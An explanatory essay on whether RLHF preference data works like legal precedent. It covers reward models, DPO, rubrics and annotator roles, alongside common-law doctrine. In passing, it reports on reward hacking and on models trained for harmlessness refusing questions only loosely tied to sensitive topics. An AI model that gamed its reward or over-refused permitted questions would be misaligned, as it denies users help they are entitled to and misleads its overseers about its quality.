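# Does RLHF preference data already amount to case-based alignment?

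## How preference data is made and used, and what a precedent is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices. Someone reads a prompt and two answers to it and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train the model to give the sort of answer people picked. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022, and most companies that build chat assistants have used some version of it since.

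Case-based alignment is a newer proposal to guide a model with a readable collection of judged cases, which people or the model itself look up and apply to new cases. It borrows from the common law, the legal tradition of England, the United States and many other countries, in which past court decisions are part of the law. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes one version, from researchers at the University of Washington, in which experts evaluate the cases. An RLHF dataset looks similar, since it too is a collection of decisions about particular situations. Whether it already works as case law depends on what preference labels and precedents each contain.

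### One label, from the prompt to the trained model

A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict text from a very large collection of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the result as a document generator that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers use preference data at this stage, usually after fine-tuning the model on example answers.

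In *Lecture 8* of his online course on RLHF, Lambert gives a toy example in which the prompt asks for the capital of France. One answer is just "Paris". The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator, the person who chooses between the answers, prefers the longer one. The record of that choice, called a preference label, consists of the prompt, the two answers and which one was chosen.

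The two answers being compared usually come from the model in training or a closely related one. Models differ in how they write, and Lambert explains in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that labels on a closely related model's answers make training more reliable. The form of the question varies. In Anthropic's early work, annotators talked with the model and marked their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so allows no ties. The public comparison site Arena allows ties. Most of this detail is lost before training, because almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected".

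Annotators work from written instructions. The company buying the data and the vendor supplying it agree on these instructions, which are long and cover priorities and corner cases. Labs normally keep them private, but OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, which explain in detail how to rank answers by whether they are helpful, truthful and harmless. The data arrives in weekly batches. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000 and expects the buyer to discard much of the data from the early batches.

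A chosen answer only has to seem better to the annotator than the alternative on the screen, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong. The Paris label shows only that one annotator preferred the longer answer to the one-word answer, not that the longer answer is the right reply.

The labels on their own cannot score an answer that nobody has compared. For that the developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes any prompt and response and returns a single number, r. The usual assumption, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives as the common one, is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

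P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives the longer Paris answer (A) a score of 2.4 and the one-word answer (B) a score of 1.4. The gap is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted probability that annotators would choose A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would also give 73%, because only the gap matters. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

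Fitting means adjusting the network until its predictions match the labels as well as they can. The standard penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the annotator's choice. At a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring the longer answer and 1.31 for a label favoring the shorter one. Labels the model considered less probable also change the scores more. A label for the longer answer widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, and a label for the shorter one narrows it with a weight of 0.73. If 73 annotators in 100 preferred the longer answer, these changes would cancel at a gap of about 1, and the scores would settle there.

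In practice most pairs get far fewer than 100 votes, and the reward model has to generalise. A label affects new cases because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the Paris label also shifts the scores of answers about Rome, and perhaps of answers about income tax. Lambert objects that the single number r combines too much: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the influence of the annotator's culture and the interface.

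In the last step, the developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because hard optimisation tends to produce responses that score well without being any better, a failure researchers call reward hacking. Once trained, the model answers from its weights, without consulting the Paris label or any other.

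Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels, making the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less. DPO replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula with a score based on how much more likely the response is under the language model than under a frozen copy of the starting model.

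### Human preference data in late 2026

Annotators' choices are now one of several training signals. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace this change in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. InstructGPT was trained with a single pipeline of example answers, a reward model and reinforcement learning. In 2023, Meta trained Llama 2 with multiple rounds of RLHF and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A year later, it used Llama 3's reward model only to filter responses and did the preference training with DPO.

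The next development was verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and no annotator is needed. *Lecture 5* of Lambert's course gives an example in which the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and gets a reward of 1 if it answers 77. DeepSeek made this kind of training central to R1 in January 2025. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then having one student model learn from all of them.

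None of this helps much when there is nothing to check. For example, no test can settle which of two explanations of opportunity cost is clearer. Lambert writes that models trained to reason with verifiable rewards are still trained with large amounts of RLHF.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's October report on its open models, describes a reinforcement-learning stage that sends some responses to a verifier and others to a reward model. For the larger model, Super, NVIDIA then built several specialists, including an "alignment teacher" for chat, which it trained mainly by RLHF on a blend that included newly collected preference data. The alignment teacher supplied the training signal for 20% of the prompts in the first round of merging and 30% in the second, the largest share of any specialist in that round. So in 2026 a developer with plenty of checkable tasks was still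 collecting preference data and using it for a substantial part of the final model's training.

The reward model in pipelines like this has changed, though. NVIDIA uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment before it scores. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) receives the conversation and two candidate responses, works through the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and lower the risk of reward hacking. Nano's developers still used human labels to train their judge, drawing on the human-annotated dataset HelpSteer3 and choices by Arena's users, along with some synthetic safety data. They rewarded the judge for matching the recorded rankings and scores and for keeping to the format, but not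 for giving the same reasons as the annotators.

Some developers replace human annotators with a model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as Caputo explains, a model compares the pairs under a written list of principles, the constitution, and the resulting preference labels train the final model as human ones would. Lambert reports that many new projects use no human data, which is expensive and slow to collect, and that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from the second half of 2026, describes post-training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution. It also lists "preference selection" among the tasks crowd workers still do for the company.

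Rubrics are the other main alternative. A rubric splits the quality of a response into explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a judging model assesses each criterion and a formula combines the results into a reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models, which need extensive human annotation, with rubrics and a generative reward model, and that "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" was enough.

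*JudgmentBench* (2026) counts preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of supervision where answers cannot be verified, but each can be derived from the other. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that developers can turn rubric scores into preference labels and train on those with DPO, and *JudgmentBench* lists work that learns rubrics from preferences. The developers of NVIDIA's alignment teacher used both by averaging scores over a rubric to compare each response with a fixed one from another company's model.

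It is hard to tell how much the closed labs rely on human labels. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and that there is little transparency about the process. Caputo writes that all the leading labs use it, but the company documents he cites for this date from 2022 and 2023. Even among open models, Lambert knows of none released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it; the largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. The public evidence suggests that human preference labels matter most for tone, clarity and other qualities with no right answer, and that developers now often use them to train a judge of the model's answers rather than the model directly.

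### What a precedent contains, and what a later court may do with it

A precedent is a court's past decision on particular facts. Later courts must follow it or explain why they need not. Most court cases never become precedents because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains, the parties in most cases agree about the law and dispute what happened. A precedent comes from a case in which the court had to settle a point of law.

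A famous precedent began in 1928, when a friend bought May Donoghue a bottle of ginger beer in a café in Paisley, Scotland. The glass was opaque, and she had already drunk some when, by her account, a decomposing snail came out with the rest. She fell ill. Because her friend had paid, she had no contract to sue on, so she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three votes to two that she had a case if her story was true, because a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the person who finally consumes its product.

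The encyclopedia divides a typical judgment into the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling and the result. Roughly, a judgment consists of facts, an outcome and reasons. In Donoghue, the facts are the bottle, the snail, the illness and the missing contract, and the outcome is that Mrs Donoghue's claim could go ahead. The reasons take up most of the text. In the leading opinion, Lord Atkin argued that we must take reasonable care not to injure our neighbours, who in law are any people so closely affected by our acts that we ought to have them in mind.

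How widely the case applies depends heavily on those reasons. Ginger beer is a beverage, but the encyclopedia points out that it is also a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that can cause injury if made carelessly. The facts and the outcome fit all four descriptions. Under the first, the case covers only drinks, and under the last it covers most manufactured goods. Lawyers read the whole judgment to find the right level of generality, and its reasoning tends to favour one level over the others. They are looking for the ratio decidendi, or ratio, which is the reason on which the decision rests and the part that binds later courts. Other remarks in the judgment do not bind. Judges seldom state the ratio as a formula, and when they do, the exact wording is not binding, so even a long opinion leaves some reconstruction to do.

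A later court may follow the precedent if its case falls within the ratio. A few years after *Donoghue* (1932), the Privy Council followed it in an appeal from Australia and found for a man who had caught dermatitis from chemicals left in his woollen underwear. *Donoghue* was about a drink, but its reasoning also applied to the underwear.

A court may also distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Suppose a later drinker had read a recall notice for that batch of ginger beer and drunk it anyway. A court might find for the manufacturer because of the warning. The encyclopedia gives two formal limits on distinguishing. The new ruling must keep the elements of the old one and add to them, and it must still produce the old result on the old facts. A ruling based on the recall notice meets both limits, because there was no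 warning in Donoghue. The court could not rely on the lack of a contract, because there was no contract in the 1932 case either, and relying on it now would amount to calling that decision wrong.

Overruling an earlier decision means declaring it wrong, which takes away its binding force. Few courts have that power. A lower court may distinguish a higher court's decision but not overrule it. A court that can overrule its own decisions generally needs more than disagreement; the earlier decision may have to be "clearly" or "plainly" wrong. The United States Supreme Court overruled its own abortion precedents in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. Caputo notes that the majority treated adherence to precedent as a norm and "not an inexorable command".

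A court's decision remains binding, even if it was mistaken, until a court with the power to overrule it does so. Lawyers call this norm stare decisis, standing by what has been decided. In everyday life, a person who comes to doubt an earlier choice normally reconsiders it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a main difference between legal and personal reasoning. Theorists disagree about what in a decision is binding, and their formal accounts differ most over decisions that give no reasons.

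A preference label is a decision without a written opinion. The prompt and the two answers are its facts, and the annotator's choice is its outcome. The annotator who preferred the longer Paris answer may have wanted the history, liked the landmark, or found a one-word answer curt, and the label would be the same in each case. Yet those reasons call for different choices when the next person is in a hurry, or when the extra detail turns out to be false. A judge with a record like this would know about the bottle, the snail and who won, but could not tell from it whether the case was about drinks or about manufactured goods in general. A reward model is trained on many thousands of labels, and the pattern across them may make up for what each one leaves out. Or the model may fit them all using a criterion that no annotator had in mind.

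## The argument that a preference label is a precedent

A short argument turns preference data into case law. It has three premises:

1. A precedent is a past case that people may take as an example or a rule for later ones.
2. A preference label decides a particular case.
3. Training makes a model's later answers depend on such decisions.

If all three are true, a preference dataset is a body of precedent.

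The first premise defines a precedent as a previous case "which is or may be taken as an example or rule for subsequent cases". The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart took this definition from the Oxford English Dictionary in 1934, and Caputo adopts it for his comparison of law and AI. It is very broad, since it requires no court or written opinion and nobody has to follow the earlier case. A chess game that players study for its opening would qualify. This breadth makes the argument easier to defend, but the conclusion may then amount to less than the word "precedent" suggests.

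### How a model resembles a judge

Caputo gives the argument most of its support. He begins with a judge deciding a new case, such as a slip-and-fall claim. She reads the statutes and earlier decisions, looks for patterns in them and extends those patterns to the facts. The next judge can then draw on her ruling. In his account, a language model has the same structure. The prompt is the new case, the training data takes the place of precedent, and the model extends patterns from that data to the prompt. Its answer is "a kind of holding", the legal term for what a court decides.

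So far, this argument would make every web page in the pretraining data a precedent, including the ones that lead a model to complete "Once upon a" with "time". Caputo comes closer to preference labels in a later passage, where he treats pretraining data as a general background of language and concepts. He compares fine-tuning to "the set of precedents on point", the decisions a lawyer would select for a particular dispute, and names RLHF among the techniques that make specific cases more salient to a model.

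Caputo's article sometimes treats alignment training, including RLHF, as precedent and sometimes as the values that guide a judge when precedent doesn't settle a case. In the introduction, he writes that developers turn to alignment when they want more from a model than "precedent-matching", much as a judge turns to justice or policy when the precedents allow several results. He draws a similar distinction when he applies the theory of Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who held that judges must read past decisions in the light of moral principles. He compares pretraining to the past decisions and Constitutional AI to the principles.

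Chen and Zhang (2025) offer a second, more modest piece of support in *Case Law Grounding*. They built a system in which people or language models look up past decisions before making a new one. While reviewing earlier work, they remark that one can read data points as cases, and that training a classifier on human-annotated data already grounds its decisions in cases. The remark also applies to a reward model, which learns to predict which of two responses an annotator chose. But they caution that problems in how researchers collected many datasets limit how well those datasets represent subjective judgement.

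### Three conclusions of different strength

The most modest conclusion is that preference labels are cases. Each label records a particular situation and what somebody decided about it, and a model can learn from the collection. Chen and Zhang hold this view, which seems hard to reject.

A stronger conclusion is that labels work as precedents whose reasons are missing. Caputo comes closest to this view. He compares fine-tuning to the precedents on point, but complains that nobody can really understand what RLHF puts into a model, because it relies on people's feedback and not on clear principles. Two other groups agree that the reasons are missing but don't claim that a label has the force of a precedent. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, observe that each data point records a choice but not the reason for it. Buyl, Khalaf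 and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators with judges who have discretion, and point out that a bare choice hides how the annotator balanced conflicting principles.

None of these authors defends the strongest conclusion, that RLHF already is case-based alignment and an explicit case law would add nothing. Caputo presents case-based reasoning as a way of moving beyond simple RLHF, and has since begun working with the University of Washington team that proposed it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of which he is a lead author, counts RLHF among the "fallible methods" of current alignment and discusses repositories of past decisions as a separate approach, inspired by legal reasoning. Chen and Zhang would have had little reason to build a look-up system if training on labels did the same job.

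The strongest conclusion still has some support. In the Washington proposal, as Caputo describes it, experts discuss a set of starting cases, a language model produces variations on them, and members of the public judge an AI's responses to the new cases. He expects that developers could then train a model on the finished collection. That model would answer from its weights without consulting any case, just as a model does after RLHF. Since both methods learn from judged cases, anything explicit case law adds must come from how people build and maintain the collection, or from looking cases up when a new question arises.

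### What a label decides

Buyl and colleagues illustrate the annotator's task with a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One reply tells the user to see a doctor now and mentions depression, diabetes and even a brain tumour. Another assures the user that they are certainly healthy and should relax and get enough sleep. The first may terrify someone who has been staying up late, and the second may keep a sick person away from a doctor. An annotator who sees only these two replies has to pick one, and the label will record it as chosen, so the label is not a ruling that the reply is acceptable.

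Collecting more labels does not solve the problem, because a reward model's scores only rank replies relative to one another. Even if annotators compared every pair of replies and never disagreed, the resulting ranking would not show which replies are acceptable, since all of them could be, or none.

Courts also make comparative judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trustee who wrongly hands trust property to someone who pays nothing for it and doesn't know of the wrong. When the trust's beneficiary sues to get the property back, the court has to decide which of two innocent parties has the better claim. Its ruling settles the matter because one of them must end up with the property. An annotator, however, compares only two of the many replies a model could write. If the model later produces a third, the label doesn't cover it. Buyl and colleagues likewise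 note that a choice gives little guidance on how to judge other phrasings.

A label is most like a ruling when one of the two responses is a refusal, because choosing the refusal is close to deciding that the model should not give the other answer. Early assistants learned a lot from such choices. Caputo cites Anthropic's finding that annotators rewarded evasive answers when the aim was harmlessness, and that models trained this way refused questions even loosely related to a sensitive subject. The annotators had made something like rulings about when to answer, and the models applied them much too broadly.

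Developers can also build a standard into the comparison. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, annotators with legal training first write a rubric of what a sound response must contain. A set of rules or a language model then scores the candidate responses. To count as chosen, a response must outscore the rejected one by at least 10% and rank in the top 50%. An annotator checks each pair against the rubric, and the developers keep only the pairs where the annotator agrees with the automatic result. A chosen response has therefore met a standard of sorts, but ranking in the top half is still a comparison and may not mean much if the other responses are weak. The judgement about what is legally sound comes from the rubric.

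A preference label could act as a ruling even when there is no correct answer. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use in such cases, as with two poems or two tones of voice. Courts face similar questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases in which the legal arguments on each side are equal, or in which nobody can rank the competing considerations. The law would then permit more than one result, and the court changes the law by choosing one, without making a mistake. A label on two poems could change the standard for a model's style in the same way if the developer treated it as settling the question. Whether annotators have the standing to settle anything is a separate issue. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks whether their judgements extend the designers' own, serve as evidence or exercise authority.

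So the second premise is true if "decides a case" means that someone compared two responses and picked one, but mostly false if it means that someone ruled on how a model ought to respond.

### Being shaped by a decision and being bound by it

The third premise is true, since the purpose of training is to change the model's later answers. But a past event can influence a decision without being a precedent for it. Following a precedent means treating the earlier decision as a reason for the new one. A judge's strict upbringing may lead her to hand down longer sentences, but a lawyer would not cite it as a reason for a long sentence.

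Chen and Zhang faced a version of this problem in their own system. They write that showing someone relevant past cases is probably not enough, because nobody then knows whether that person regarded the cases as precedents or used them at all. So they have the decision-maker, whether a person or a language model, mark each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable. RLHF has no such step, because the model isn't shown any preference labels when it answers.

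The difference is clearest when the earlier decision looks wrong. Caputo quotes the legal scholar P. S. Atiyah, who sees the core of a system of precedent as the requirement that judges sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. Schauer's *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* uses the same feature to distinguish precedent from ordinary analogy. A person who reasons by analogy normally looks for an earlier case that helps, whereas a judge may be bound by a precedent that does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the House of Lords held from the late nineteenth century until 1966 that it could not overrule even its own decisions.

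Training automatically applies a correction for each label, and the correction is larger when the reward model gave that label a lower probability. This makes training seem stricter still at first, but a label's final effect depends on the other labels. If, for simplicity, the model is fitted only to the pair of answers about Paris, where 100 annotators split 73 to 27 in favour of the longer one, it predicts a 73% chance of the longer answer winning, from a score gap of 0.99. One more vote for the short answer lowers the prediction to 72.3% and the gap to 0.96. If the split had been 7,300 to 2,700, the extra vote would have moved the prediction by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. It would take 47 extra votes to turn the original split of 73 to 27 into a majority for the short answer.

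*Donoghue v Stevenson* was a three-to-two decision. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those five votes would give Mrs Donoghue a 60% chance of winning if the case were decided again. Lower courts, however, had to follow the decision, because a bare majority in the House of Lords bound them as firmly as a unanimous one.

A label can matter much more if it is the only one of its kind. The training penalty keeps falling as the gap widens in favour of the chosen response, so if no other label opposes it, training keeps widening the gap. Labels on other prompts also change the same weights, and training eventually ends, but one choice about an unusual request might still shape how the model handles similar requests. A court that is the first to decide a question has this kind of influence because the law grants it, whereas an annotator has it only because the dataset happens to contain no similar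 labels.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of authority a decision can have. It has theoretical authority if there is good reason to think it correct, given who made it and what time and evidence they had. It has practical authority if it helps to make the law what it is, as common-law precedents do. Developers treat preference labels as evidence. They discard batches they do not trust, and *LegalRewardBench* drops every pair on which the annotator and the automatic scoring disagree. This makes good sense if the aim is to predict what people like. Common-law courts allow themselves much less freedom to discard decisions. They may disregard a decision if the court that made it overlooked a precedent binding on it, but not simply because the decision was poorly made.

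A legal system could have a less strict doctrine of precedent than the common law's, under which only correct decisions bind later courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that where the law allowed more than one result, the first court's choice could bind later courts without anyone having to follow a mistake. Lawyers often overlook this when they assume that precedents must bind even when they are wrong, on the grounds that a duty to follow only correct decisions would add nothing to the duty to apply the law. Many questions of tone and style would fit the less strict doctrine well. But RLHF does not implement it either, because later annotators with different tastes can outvote the person who first chose between the two poems.

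### Many labels in agreement

A defender of the argument can reply that the common law is the wrong comparison. In civil-law jurisdictions such as France and Louisiana, where the law rests mainly on legislated codes, a single decision does not bind later courts, but a long series of decisions that agree on a point carries great weight. A court may still depart from it. Lawyers call this *jurisprudence constante*, or settled case law. Caputo limits his article to the common law but suggests in a footnote that this doctrine might be worth exploring for alignment. He cites Robert Henry, who argued in 1929 that it might be a "more simple, certain, and adaptable" form of precedent than stare decisis.

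The argument that a preference label is a precedent is strongest when it doesn't require any single label to be binding. In RLHF, one label has almost no force, thousands that agree have a great deal, and newer labels can weaken an old pattern without anyone formally overruling it. French law on civil wrongs is a close parallel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formal law consists of five fairly short articles of the Civil Code, around which the courts have built a vast body of decisions. Lawyers cite those decisions in argument, but the judgment itself must cite at least one of the articles and does not mention the earlier cases. The instructions that annotators work from would correspond to the code, and their labels to the decisions, which shape the result but go unmentioned in it.

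The argument does need the labels to agree, but training does not. A split of 73 to 27 is hardly a settled line of precedent, yet reinforcement learning can turn it into something like a fixed rule. Training penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, and β is the strength of that penalty. If training reached the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the model's odds of giving answer A rather than B would be its starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. With a gap of 1 and a β of 0.1, that factor is e^10, or about 22,000. A model that began by giving the two Paris answers equally often would then give the longer one about 22,000 times as often as the shorter one, so users would almost never see the answer that more than a quarter of the annotators preferred. Real training may not get that far, but it pushes in that direction.

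Buyl and colleagues add that legal precedents build up case by case, which leaves time for review and correction, whereas a deployed model can repeat the annotators' judgements across millions of conversations at once. They warn that if this discretion stays hidden, preference-based alignment could become a "kangaroo court", with arbitrary judgements and no accountability.

Judges also do more than find the pattern that best fits a line of decisions. On Dworkin's theory, as Caputo summarises it, an interpretation has to match most of the important precedents and also state a principle of justice. A judge may therefore reject a reading that fits the past decisions well if no principle could justify it. If annotators usually pick the longer answer, "longer is better" fits the labels well, and a reward model will learn it whether or not length has any value. French lawyers can list the decisions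 they think make up a settled line and argue over whether a new case belongs with them. In a reward model, the weights determine which labels count as similar. Caputo takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein the objection that any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways, and it applies fully here.

It is also unclear whether a settled line of decisions binds civil-law judges at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may follow it because they sincerely believe it is likely to be correct. Appellate judges tend to have more experience than the judges below them, they sit in large panels where they can pool their views, and they have more time. On that account, the line of decisions is strong evidence of what the law is, and a mass of agreeing labels could likewise be strong evidence of what people want. The strength of that evidence depends on why the annotators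 agree. Annotators make up in numbers for what they lack in seniority and time, but numbers only cancel out mistakes that vary from person to person. If most annotators mistake length for quality, the reward model will learn that mistake more firmly from ten thousand labels than from ten.

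## Whose decision a label records

A precedent gets part of its force from whoever decided the case. The three judges who found for Mrs Donoghue bound the lower courts because of the office they held, and three law professors who reached the same conclusion with better arguments would have bound nobody. It therefore matters whether annotators are entitled to settle anything.

Papers on RLHF seldom state which of Coyne's three roles annotators are meant to play: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence or exercising authority. Yet each role calls for a different way of hiring, instructing and checking annotators.

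### Clerk, witness or lawmaker

On the extension model, annotators label the cases the designers don't have time for, answering as they think the designers would. The designers should therefore hire people likely to reproduce their choices, ask questions such as which response best fits company policy, and test the answers against "gold-standard" labels the designers wrote themselves. They can drop annotators who diverge too far. If several people label the same pair and disagree, the designers can treat the minority as noise and keep only the majority label. Coyne sees no reason why the designers shouldn't overrule a label that looks wrong to them.

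Such a label is like a draft opinion that a clerk writes for a judge. However good the draft is, it has no force until the judge signs it, and any precedent it then sets is the judge's. Designers could adopt labels in the same way, but they are unlikely to read most of the many thousands in a dataset.

On the evidence model, annotators know or reveal something that the designers don't know. Designers who ignored them would be making a mistake in reasoning but not disobeying anyone. Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about a community's views. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, the designers should look for expertise and ask annotators what they know. Agreement among annotators is then good evidence that they are right, and a simple majority may be enough. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, by which the majority of a large group is very likely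 to be right if each person is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent.

If the question is whether people find a song lyric offensive, the designers need a representative sample, or people who are good at judging what their community thinks. They should ask what most people would find offensive, and they shouldn't expect the annotators to agree. They should also keep the percentages, such as a 60–40 split, because those are the finding.

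In both cases the label works like a witness's testimony, which may determine the outcome of a trial but does not bind a later court that has better evidence.

On the authority model, designers have a reason to follow the annotators because of who the annotators are, even when they seem to have chosen badly. This is the only model on which a label resembles a ruling. Coyne compares the annotators to a "mini-legislature". They should be a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers should ask them directly whether the system ought to be able to produce a given response. Testing whether they agree with each other or with the company would make little sense, because they are setting the standard. How to combine their votes is a question of fairness, and majority rule is the usual starting point.

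Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority flatly inconsistent, because selecting people for their agreement with the company removes the independence that would give them authority. Evidence and authority can be combined, but extension and evidence usually conflict, unless the designers want annotators to track the facts or the community's views.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked of annotators

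*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers on each task. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7. Once work began, the researchers used a shared chat room to answer questions about edge cases, and they rewrote instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent.

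A change in those instructions shows that the labels recorded OpenAI's decision about which criteria came first. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluations. A contractor could therefore choose one answer in training and the other in evaluation without changing her mind about either.

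Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they are aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, as well as to those of the contractors and of the customers who supplied most of the prompts. They do not claim that any of these groups is the right source. Coyne classes the pipeline as extension, with a reservation. Candidates for the labeling work also had to say which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, which suggests that OpenAI wanted knowledge its researchers lacked.

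Coyne also objects that instructions like OpenAI's, which told contractors to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", don't specify whether annotators should apply company policy, their own views or the community's. Annotators may interpret the instructions differently, and the dataset will then mix labels that apply company policy with labels that express annotators' own views, without recording which are which.

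Anthropic's early project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), instead mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic picked workers for the quality of their conversations with the model and hoped that the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. Agreement between the crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers, measured later, was only about 63%. OpenAI's screening would have treated that as a reason to reject workers, but Anthropic had not filtered on agreement. Coyne classes this pipeline as evidence.

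The crowdworkers were also well placed to judge helpfulness because they had written the requests themselves, whereas OpenAI's contractors often had to guess what a customer had wanted. For the harmlessness data, the crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then chose the *more* harmful of its two replies, so training would discourage the reply they picked.

Anthropic gave its workers some guidance. The written instructions included worked examples. If someone asked the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta and the model made up a figure, workers were never to reward the model. Researchers also discussed difficult cases with a core group of workers on Slack, where they were in touch every day. Coyne thinks this mixed the researchers' judgement with the workers' own. When the researchers first chose which workers to keep, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of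 the data.

Bai and colleagues considered checking workers against gold-standard labels but decided against it for practical reasons, including that people who discussed harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores. They did not argue that the workers had a right to make the final decision. However, they thought that private companies should not be the only ones making such decisions, and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could produce preference data, under a structure that gave more of society a say. Labels from such a body would have a much stronger claim to authority than those of either 2022 project.

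Both companies have since changed their methods. *Constitutional AI* (late 2022) used human labels only for helpfulness and had a model supply the labels for harmlessness. Coyne sees the designers' choice of constitutional principles as extension, and the model's application of them as closer to evidence from its pretraining data about what the words mean. Anthropic still has people review conversations from users who have opted in, to improve its models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language report from September 2026.

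Leaked documents have revealed more about OpenAI's recent practice. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve the company's models. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, contractors score replies against guidelines on flattery, emojis, patronising tones and claims to personal experience. ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but not that it likes to do something "as a chef". One reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Scoring a reply is a different task from choosing between two, but these reviewers, much like the InstructGPT contractors, apply a policy that somebody else writes and can change.

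The scale is very different. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that some projects have more than 10,000 contractors, including reviewers who audit the others' work. Cox (2026) first reported the firings in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. A model might apply OpenAI's guidelines as well as a person does, so insisting on human work suggests that OpenAI also wants evidence of how people react. A fear of training models on AI-written text would explain the ban too. Another contractor, who has worked for several firms, admitted to sometimes choosing at random or picking the worse answer on purpose. Those labels have no standing under any of Coyne's models, but they look the same as the other labels.

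### Whether annotators can have authority at all

Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no authority just from doing the job. A group of annotators might gain it if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the designers had agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by their decisions.

Coyne defines "authority" as the ability to give others a somewhat binding reason to act, even if they disagree, and without relying on superior knowledge. Authority in this sense need not involve commands, so the word can apply to people clicking through pairs of answers, even if it may sound too grand for them.

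A harder problem is that annotators are usually asked about something else, such as which response is more harmful. Someone who answers that question appears to be a witness reporting on harm. Coyne replies that many prompts are so open-ended, and many cases so hard, that choosing is better described as settling the matter. An annotator who simply says which response she prefers need not be giving evidence of anything. This seems right, but market researchers also collect evidence by asking people what they prefer, and a survey doesn't bind the company that paid for it. However the question is worded, the answers have no authority unless the company has agreed to abide by them.

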